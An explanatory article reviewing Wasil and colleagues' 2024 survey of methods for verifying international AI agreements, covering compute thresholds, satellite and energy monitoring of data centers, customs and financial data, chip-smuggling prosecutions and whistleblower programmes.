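# Wasil and colleagues' 2024 survey of verification methods for international AI agreements

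## What did the paper set out to verify, and how did it sort the methods?

In arms control, verification means detecting whether a party is breaking an agreement, as distinct from enforcement, which is the response to a breach. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have relied on verification for decades. States photograph each other's missile silos from orbit, and inspectors count warheads, read factory records and check the seals on stored nuclear material. More recently, researchers have asked whether anything similar could work for artificial intelligence, where the activity to be verified is computation and the equipment is also used for ordinary business.

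*Verification methods for international AI agreements* surveys ways to check compliance with such agreements. Akash Wasil, of Georgetown University and the ERA AI Fellowship at Cambridge, wrote it with Tom Reed and Jack William Miller, also of the fellowship, and Peter Barnett, an independent researcher. They posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 28 August 2024 and a revision on 4 November. The paper also appeared at RegML, a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference.

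Wasil and colleagues worry most about loss of control, meaning a powerful AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They argue that safeguards may take years or decades of research, and that developers racing one another will not wait that long. An international agreement could slow the race or, more drastically, move advanced AI development into a joint international project and outlaw it everywhere else. States are much more likely to accept rules they can check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which the survey relies on here, studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties for AI would shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. One of those preparations is a secure and affordable way to check hardware "given inspection access", so Baker's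 optimism assumes a good deal of consent from the inspected state.

### What an agreement would limit

The survey covers two kinds of violation. The first is an unauthorized training run, which exceeds an agreed amount of computation, lacks a required licence, or uses forbidden data or algorithms. The second is an unauthorized data center, which breaks agreed limits on size, number, location or the networking between its chips.

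A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The total depends on hardware and time:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak in actual use × seconds

A compute threshold is the total FLOP above which an agreement forbids or regulates training. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems at about 10²⁵ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about a hundred times the 2024 figure.

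Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he credited many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

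This complicates an agreement that counts FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for proposals that rely on compute verification, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough for dangerous work. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more, and that the damage depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Lowering the threshold would help, but verifiers would then have more runs to watch. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed even a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by 2030.

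Developers have begun to discuss limits based on measures other than FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before its later stages of training. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies individually commit to such limits. Between rival states, a limit on loss would probably be harder to check from outside than a limit on FLOP, because loss is measured by the developer and can't be inferred from the size of a building.

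### The building and the computation inside it

A training run is a temporary process that takes place in a data center. Analysts measure a data center's capacity in FLOP per second or in H100-equivalents, which express its computing power as a number of NVIDIA H100 chips. Capacity limits how much the site can compute, but analysts can't tell from capacity alone what it is computing.

Rough arithmetic shows how wide that gap is. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and it is reasonable to assume that a large training run gets 40% of that. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in about 29. In one month, the site could complete one run of 10²⁶ FLOP or ten runs of 10²⁵, or it could do no training and use existing models to answer customers' questions. Only the first would violate a threshold set just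 below 10²⁶, although the building, chips and owner are the same in all three cases.

Even when nobody is hiding anything, outsiders have trouble learning how AI developers use their computing power. Epoch AI tracks the world's largest data centers and lists Colossus 1 at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, with SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic as its user. But outsiders have to estimate how the big developers divide their computing power among research, training and serving users, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a tool for doing so. Epoch AI also looked for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by searching for benchmark scores that matched models of known size. For several models, the developers had released too little information for a direct estimate. A state trying to conceal a training run would leave less evidence than these companies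 do.

If an agreement bans a data center outright, verifiers only need to find it. If the agreement permits the data center but restricts its use, they also need some way to see what happens inside. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that even an on-site inspector would probably need chips that log activity. A state could also split a training run across several smaller sites, none of which would stand out.

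Wasil and colleagues apply one test to both violations, which is that verification should ideally give "early and reliable warning signs". They trace this standard to a 1946 US State Department report on the control of atomic energy. Warning is early if it comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable if a violation is very likely to be detected. They don't specify a number of days or a probability. The arithmetic above suggests how demanding "early" has become. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025. On the same assumptions, a site of that size finishes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. Construction takes far longer, so a warning about an illicit data center is much more likely to be early than a warning about an illicit run in a lawful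 one.

### Ten methods, sorted by whose cooperation they need

Wasil and colleagues assume throughout that one party is actively hiding a data center or a training run. They sort verification methods by whose cooperation each requires. National technical means need no approval from the suspected state. Access-dependent methods are inspections, which the suspected state must allow. Hardware-dependent methods work only if chip makers build agreed features into AI chips.

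The table follows the authors' own ordering by how much further research each method needs, from least to most, with the reason they give.

| Method | What it involves | Category | Research still needed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Insiders report violations | National technical means | Least: precedents exist |
| Customs data analysis | Trade records show where AI hardware goes | National technical means | The US already monitors semiconductor exports |
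| Financial intelligence | Payments point to large hardware purchases | National technical means | Precedents exist |
| Remote sensing | Satellites and aircraft look for buildings and heat | National technical means | States already monitor one another by satellite |
| Chip factory inspections | Inspectors check how many chips a plant makes, and of what kind | Access-dependent | Expertise exists; the standards to require are undecided |
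| Data center inspections | Inspectors check chips, logs and capacity | Access-dependent | Expertise exists; the standards to require are undecided |
| Energy monitoring | Power use hints at computation | National technical means | The technique exists; little work connects it to data centers and training |
| AI developer inspections | Inspectors interview staff and review code and records | Access-dependent | Expertise exists; the standards to require are undecided |
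| Chip location tracking | Chips allow remote checks of their position | Hardware-dependent | The hardware needs further research |
| Chip-based reporting | Firmware or drivers signal forbidden use | Hardware-dependent | Most: hardware, firmware and drivers all need further research |

The four readiest methods in this ordering all work without the suspected state's consent. But the reasons in the last column mostly concern whether somebody has used the tool before, often for another purpose, so a method that needs hardly any research may still have a poor chance of catching a hidden training run. The paper's precedent for whistleblowers, for example, is a US programme that pays people who report securities fraud. That programme shows that rewards can bring insiders forward in a country whose laws protect them, but it is weak evidence that they would do the same for an engineer inside a secret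 state project.

The categories also overlap more than the sorting rule implies. Data center inspections belong to the access category, but they reveal much less about training without chips that log activity. Wasil and colleagues consider factory inspections most useful for checking that new chips have the agreed features. Whether a hardware-dependent method needs the suspected state's agreement depends on where that state gets its chips. If it imports them, the exporting countries could in principle agree among themselves to use the method. If it makes its own, it controls the chip maker whose cooperation the method requires.

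### What "national technical means" meant in 1972

The authors borrow the term "national technical means" from arms control and cite the Interim Agreement on strategic offensive arms, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 together with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Neither agreement provided for on-site inspection. Each side would check the other with its own national technical means, a phrase that neither text defined. In practice it covered photographic satellites, radars, and the ships, aircraft and ground stations that picked up signals from missile tests. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers, a limit that suited these instruments because a silo is easier to count from orbit than the warheads on a missile.

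Article V of the Interim Agreement and Article XII of the ABM Treaty protected the arrangement. Each party pledged not to interfere with the other's national technical means, and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification by them, though existing construction practices could continue. The original version was therefore less unilateral than its name suggests, because the satellites needed no permission to fly but got part of their value from the other side's pledges.

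Wasil and colleagues broaden the term "national technical means" to cover any method a state can use without the suspected state's approval. Remote sensing fits the traditional meaning, and energy monitoring fits it fairly well. Whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence do not, because they rely on people and records. The wider definition is useful because it groups together everything a government could start on before any treaty exists, and it keeps attention on consent, which is usually what negotiators fight over.

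Sorting the methods by whether they need the suspected country's approval obscures two differences among those that don't. First, pledges can support some of these methods more easily than others. Wasil and colleagues note that a promise not to blind satellites, similar to commitments in the later START treaties, would make remote sensing work better, but it is hard to imagine a government promising not to obstruct its own officials and engineers when they pass secrets abroad. Second, a method that doesn't need the suspect's approval may still need someone else's. Financial intelligence depends on banks and foreign regulators, and Wasil and colleagues list bank secrecy laws and a possible lack of international cooperation among its weaknesses. Because whistleblowers may be physically or digitally cut off from outside contact, they also suggest regular in-person interviews with employees,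 which would require access in a closed country.

### How the authors compiled the list, and what they left out

To compile their list of methods, Wasil and colleagues reviewed the literature on AI verification and on agreements in other fields, such as nuclear security, biosecurity and arms control. They also held an unspecified number of informal interviews with experts in technical AI governance. They write that their process is "not intended to be systematic" and that readers should not take the result as a comprehensive overview. They tested none of the methods, so the research ordering is their own judgement.

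The paper's text describes ten methods, but a summary chart and a table of limitations at the end list twelve. One extra entry comes from splitting chip-based reporting into "fixed set reporting" and "firmware-based reporting". The other is a separate method, national intelligence services, which covers human sources and intercepted communications and has no section of its own in the text. That is a large omission from the main text for readers who want to know how much a state can learn without consent, since espionage is the oldest way of doing so. The paper does caution that intelligence work can infringe on sovereignty, and that its sources are often classified, which makes it a poor basis for open discussion in an international forum.

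The authors leave enforcement, deployment and model evaluations wholly or largely to future work. On enforcement, they say only that small-scale chip smuggling would deserve a milder response than an illegal training run. They do not cover deployment, so a ban on using AI in nuclear systems or military research, for example, would need other methods. Model evaluations test for dangerous abilities in a model, and the authors note only that inspectors visiting an AI developer could check that it implements them properly. The limited treatment of evaluations matters more now than it did in 2024. According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that rules should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. An agreement based on those criteria would probably rely heavily on developer inspections, the only method under which the authors mention evaluations.

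## Can satellites and electricity data reveal a hidden data center?

Ten thousand AI chips in one building draw as much electricity as a small town. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Remote sensing and energy monitoring both make use of this. They are the only methods in the survey that are meant to detect the data center itself without the suspected state's consent.

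### Looking from above

Wasil and colleagues describe how undeclared data centers could be found using visible, infrared and other images from satellites or aircraft. Each pixel in a commercial satellite image can cover less than a metre of ground, which is enough detail to show specialized cooling units or the movement of equipment. They call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for concealed sites, because the heat from the hardware is harder to disguise than the roof above it. They also expect machine learning to speed up the search. In supervised classification, analysts label some images and use them to train a program that labels new ones. In unsupervised classification, the program groups unlabelled images, and analysts work out what each group contains.

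The survey's precedents come from nuclear monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check states' reports of their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial images of China's Lop Nur test site to reveal maintenance, new tunnelling and drilling, and a possible expansion. Both show that images can expose changes at a place analysts already watch. The location of Lop Nur was already known because China exploded its first nuclear weapon there in 1964.

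A better precedent for finding an unknown site is the discovery of Chinese missile silos in commercial satellite images, described by the political science site Good Authority. Planet, which supplied the images, operates more than 200 satellites and claims to photograph the Earth's whole land mass daily. But silos are easier to spot because they form a regular pattern of identical objects in open desert, whereas a data center can look like a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and think it may be hard even to distinguish a data center from another industrial building. They suggest that cooling equipment is the feature most likely to reveal one. In infrared images, they would look for a building that stays within a narrow temperature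 range all day because its chips run constantly.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a state could put a data center underground, camouflage it or disguise it as another energy-intensive facility. It could also pump the waste heat into a large body of water, which would weaken the infrared signature they consider very promising. They propose covering these gaps with other methods, including energy monitoring. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

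### From megawatts to FLOP

To monitor energy use, a state could obtain the electricity grid's records through espionage, which Wasil and colleagues call passive monitoring, or measure activity on the grid with its own devices, which they call active monitoring. An analyst who knows how much power a building receives can estimate how many chips it supports, then use that number to estimate how much computation they perform.

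The survey takes its precedent from economics. In a 2017 article, Michael Owyang and Hannah Shell discussed how economists had compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and used the discrepancies to suggest that the growth figures were too high. That comparison uses national totals. China now uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and a data center drawing a constant 10 MW would account for less than a thousandth of one percent of that total. Finding one building requires data on individual customers or power lines, which a government has good reason to guard. Wasil and colleagues accept that such data would be hard to get and that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. They describe the method as plausible in theory but "unproven in practice".

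An invented example shows how the conversion works and how much uncertainty it carries. Suppose a verifier learns that a building draws a steady 10 MW and assumes that it is full of H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s, or 1 kW per chip. On the earlier assumptions, a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip with 40% of it in use (the utilization), the site delivers:

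10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

It therefore takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

Both assumptions are uncertain. An H100 uses about 700 W, and the rest of the 1 kW goes to the server around it. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip, once network switches and other overheads are included. At that rate, 10 MW would support only about 6,700 chips. Utilization also varies with the software and how often the hardware fails. The table gives the number of days a 10 MW site needs to reach 10²⁵ FLOP under different assumptions.

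| Utilization | 1 kW per chip | 1.5 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58 days | 87 days |
| 40% | 29 days | 43 days |
| 50% | 23 days | 35 days |

The same power reading gives answers ranging from 23 to 87 days across the six cases. Even this range assumes that the verifier knows the chip and the number format. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, and an H100's peak in that format is nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the same utilization, using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve every figure in the table.

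The computing capacity a site gets from its power also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW of power for its computing equipment and the capacity of 818,000 H100s. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about a fifth less power, at 824 MW, but about a quarter more computing capacity, equal to 1,019,000 H100s.

Power data is most useful for setting an upper limit on how much computing a site can do. If the verifier is sure that the chips are H100s at 1 kW each, a 10 MW site would need at least about two months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, even at the full 8-bit peak. A reading can also contradict a declaration. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an unauthorized run at a known data center might be detected because the site uses more electricity than its reported work requires. But total power use can't show what the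 chips are computing.

A large, steady load doesn't prove that a site is a data center either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. A utility would notice a new 10 MW customer, but it couldn't tell from the meter alone that the customer was training AI.

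Energy monitoring also depends more on the suspected state than satellite imagery does. Koopmanschap and Barten list the utility's cooperation as a requirement, and in a closed country the utility probably answers to the government. A data center with its own power plant would not appear in grid records, though the plant might still be visible from above. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* documents that American companies are planning such sites for ordinary commercial reasons, so going off-grid may not look suspicious.

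### Measuring a site that analysts already know

Since the survey appeared, researchers have tested satellite imagery on real AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the largest effort, a public database that began with 13 American sites. The database now covers 96 sites, which Epoch AI estimates hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

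Epoch AI's analysts recognize an AI data center by a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. To estimate capacity, they count the cooling units and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those features into the amount of heat each unit can remove. The analysts then calculate:

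power for computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model did better, with output between 77% and 118% of that value. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook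 air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers, which can each house tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious outdoor fans.

Cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site could use, which is more than it normally uses. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, so an analyst working from satellite images without a meter reading would overestimate the site's computation.

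The main limitation for a verifier is that Epoch AI usually learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, permits or other databases before it turns to satellite images. For example, *The New York Times* alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Epoch AI's analysts then searched images of Madison County, spotted a large area of cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. A state hiding a data center would not publish permits or talk to newspapers, and it could avoid reusing a familiar design. Even without such secrecy, Epoch AI's central estimate is that its database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, partly because the group concentrates on large, recent sites.

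The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites in more detail. One is in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna was building a 100 MW data center. The study compares Khazna's announcements with dated images. In October 2024 Khazna said that construction had begun, and the images were consistent with this. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the visible metal framework was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images also made its original opening date of July to September 2025 look unrealistic. In April the company moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

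The earliest image of the Ajman site, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. It was taken five months before the announcement, when an early warning would have been most valuable to a verifier, but nothing in it identified the site as a data center.

The other case is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI's calculations from its cooling equipment gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, which is wide but includes the published capacity of 300 MW. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this is not an independent check on its method. In April 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight helped reveal a breach of the rules at Colossus by showing 35 gas turbines where xAI had permits for 15. xAI began dismantling the extra turbines after public complaints. A foreign government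 could refuse such a flight, though satellite images can also show turbines.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that visible-light imagery is better for tracking a data center's construction than its operation, and is poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Its study leaves thermal infrared imaging and automated detection to future research, although Wasil and colleagues had placed much of their hope in those two techniques. Thermal images are improving. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026 and advertises day and night images at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. Such images could help show whether a known building is running, but it is less clear how well they would distinguish a data center from factories that also give off heat.

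### How small a data center can escape notice

In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or something else. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center in its sample with a capacity above 10 MW. It missed four sites of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, which were the only ones below 10 MW in the available sample.

Koopmanschap and Barten use this result and evidence about cooling equipment to estimate where detection fails. They judge that analysts can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The table lists the equipment they describe and how long each size of site would need for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, using the assumptions of the 29-day example.

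| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | About 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | About 8 years |

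A 10,000-chip facility fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building would stand out. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A data center that draws less power uses the same cooling equipment as its neighbours, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

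Analysts looking for a smaller data center also have more similar buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023, which was probably an undercount. The estimate for those above 0.1 MW was 10,000 to 30,000. Analysts could examine a thousand sites one by one but would struggle with tens of thousands, and these figures exclude other buildings that look like data centers.

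The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is rough. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it is based on Clymer's single small study, and an intelligence agency with better images might find smaller sites. Four misses are too few to establish the size at which detection becomes impossible. But the high success rate came from known data centers, which is an easier test than searching a whole country. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and a program that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would produce nearly 6,000 false alarms.

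Data centers are harder to detect when someone deliberately hides them, and there is little evidence on such concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't fully rule out hidden sites of that size. Teague and colleagues expect the construction and maintenance of seabed data centers to be easier to detect than their normal operation.

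Several proposed agreements would need to find data centers at or below this limit. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit data centers above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, roughly the peak of 10,000 H100s, and require licences for those with at least a hundredth of that capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth of the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection mostly reliable. It revives the old pledge not to obstruct national technical means. Scher and colleagues don't expect those means to detect every dangerous violation, so they add legal protection and asylum for people who report one.

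## Can trade records, payments and insiders reveal what sensors miss?

A data center too small to stand out in satellite images still needs chips, money to pay for them and people to run it. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for these with customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Governments already use all three against smugglers, money launderers and fraudsters, but mostly when the people and firms involved are under their own courts' jurisdiction. A state hiding an AI project would control the courts, banks and border officials in its own territory.

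### Customs records and payments

Customs analysts would collect import and export records for AI chips, other data center equipment and raw materials. They would watch for a sudden surge of advanced chips into a region, far beyond what its declared data centers need. For example, if 60,000 chips arrived in a country whose declared sites had room for only 20,000, the other 40,000 would need an explanation.

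The survey's precedent is Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks commercial sales of American defence equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Wasil and colleagues credit it with uncovering violations of the Arms Export Control Act. But embassy staff usually make these checks in the importing country, and buyers cooperate because they want future licences, so Blue Lantern is closer to an inspection than to an analysis of trade records. A state that makes its own chips does not depend on such licences, and Wasil and colleagues concede that local production, or the use of older chips, could defeat customs analysis. They also expect it to be hard to tell components for authorized sites from those for unauthorized ones.

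Governments could also use financial intelligence to track payments for the same hardware. They could require banks to flag unusual purchases of AI equipment, monitor payments to chip makers and compare them with customs data. A large payment to a server maker from a company with no known data center would deserve a closer look.

The precedent here is the suspicious activity report, which American banks file with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme, resulting in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million in proceeds. That bank was legally required to report, but a state bank paying for a secret government project would be complicit in the project. Wasil and colleagues also concede that buyers can hide behind shell companies and that many AI purchases have legitimate uses.

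Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only two include financial intelligence: this survey and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Five of the eight include whistleblower protections.

### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls offer a real-world test of both methods, because the United States has been trying to keep advanced AI chips out of China and buyers there have been trying to get them. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. The company was not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters.

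The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents that named it as the end user. Many of the servers allegedly passed through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The department says at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another defendant, Liaw, denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

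Prosecutors valued the shipments at $510 million, which would buy about 10,200 chips at an assumed price of $400,000 for an eight-chip server. Satellites become useful for finding a data center when it has roughly that many chips.

In this case, trade records would have shown a surge in Southeast Asia, which was the wrong place, and the payments would have matched because the company there really did buy the servers. An analyst could still have asked which data centers in the region needed $2.5 billion worth of equipment, but someone would then have had to visit to check. According to the indictment, the defendants had prepared for inspections by setting out thousands of non-working replicas for a Super Micro audit in August 2025, and they later used some of them to try to deceive Commerce Department inspectors. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels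 and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

The Justice Department has not said what first prompted the investigation. It describes evidence from false documents, encrypted messages and camera footage, but mentions no alert from customs or banking data. The Commerce inspection also came late, more than two months after the $510 million batch had left. Under the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H100s could, once installed, complete two training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

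Prosecutors have described similar routes in other cases. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a front company buys the hardware legally, false documents list a customer that will never receive it, and a Southeast Asian middleman sends it on to China. In October 2026, American authorities arrested Greg Lui, a Californian accused of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million. The FBI alleges that he sold the technology to the Chinese government (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An earlier case involves an alleged plan to send chips through Thailand (MCAC, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, 2026).

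These cases show that investigators can uncover large diversions, but not what share of smuggling goes unnoticed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks on export documents as having low effectiveness. Avellar and Grunewald think such checks would work on their own only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, because documents can be forged and companies can hide their owners. A few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world, and tracking every chip through them isn't feasible. The Commerce bureau that enforces the controls also has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not fully close the gap.

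The controls also depend heavily on sellers. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Chip makers and server builders are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert the goods.

### Counting chips by owner

A verifier could instead start with the number of chips produced and work out who has them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers can increasingly spread a training run over many sites. Production is also much more concentrated than resale. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

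Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

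The one percent limit is loose, because one percent of a million chips would fill a 10,000-chip data center, which could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and a sale to a front company can make a missing chip look accounted for.

### Insiders and spies

Insiders can report where hardware is and what it is computing. Wasil and colleagues include employees, contractors and local residents among potential whistleblowers, and suggest offering them anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and money.

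Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three whistleblowers exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of up to $58 billion a day in customer funds. The firm settled for $415 million in 2016, and the three later shared $83 million, or 20% of the settlement.

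The SEC can offer such rewards because it can make the offender pay. A foreign government is unlikely to pay a fine for breaking an AI agreement, so the verifier would have to fund the reward and probably help the informant leave the country. Wasil and colleagues concede that whistleblowers may fear retaliation, lack access to important information, or give accounts that are incomplete, biased or false. Insiders may also break the rules themselves. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the sale of 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

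Legal protection for AI insiders is uneven even within the United States. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but it offers no reward. That year, senators proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. A separate proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would have rewarded people who reported export-control violations.

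The survey mentioned a forthcoming RAND study that would examine verification in more detail. It appeared in July 2025 as *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They divide verification into four tasks:

- checking that declared computing happened as described
- checking that it followed the rules
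- checking that declared data centers did no undeclared work
- checking that there are no hidden data centers

Baker and colleagues call a set of similar methods a "layer" if it covers all four tasks, so a fully working layer could verify an agreement by itself. They identify six layers. Three use features of AI chips or devices attached to them, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They class satellite images and financial audits as supplements, meaning methods that can't complete any of the four tasks or that a violator could clearly evade.

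This ranking reflects the range of violations a method could detect more than how reliably it detects them. An engineer might know about any of the four kinds of violation, while a satellite image mainly helps with hidden data centers. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the three human layers are, since that depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

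Two of the human layers also rely on the suspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary secure messaging may not protect employees under video surveillance. They suggest that the state send relevant staff on regular visits to a building secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same time so that nobody could tell who had talked.

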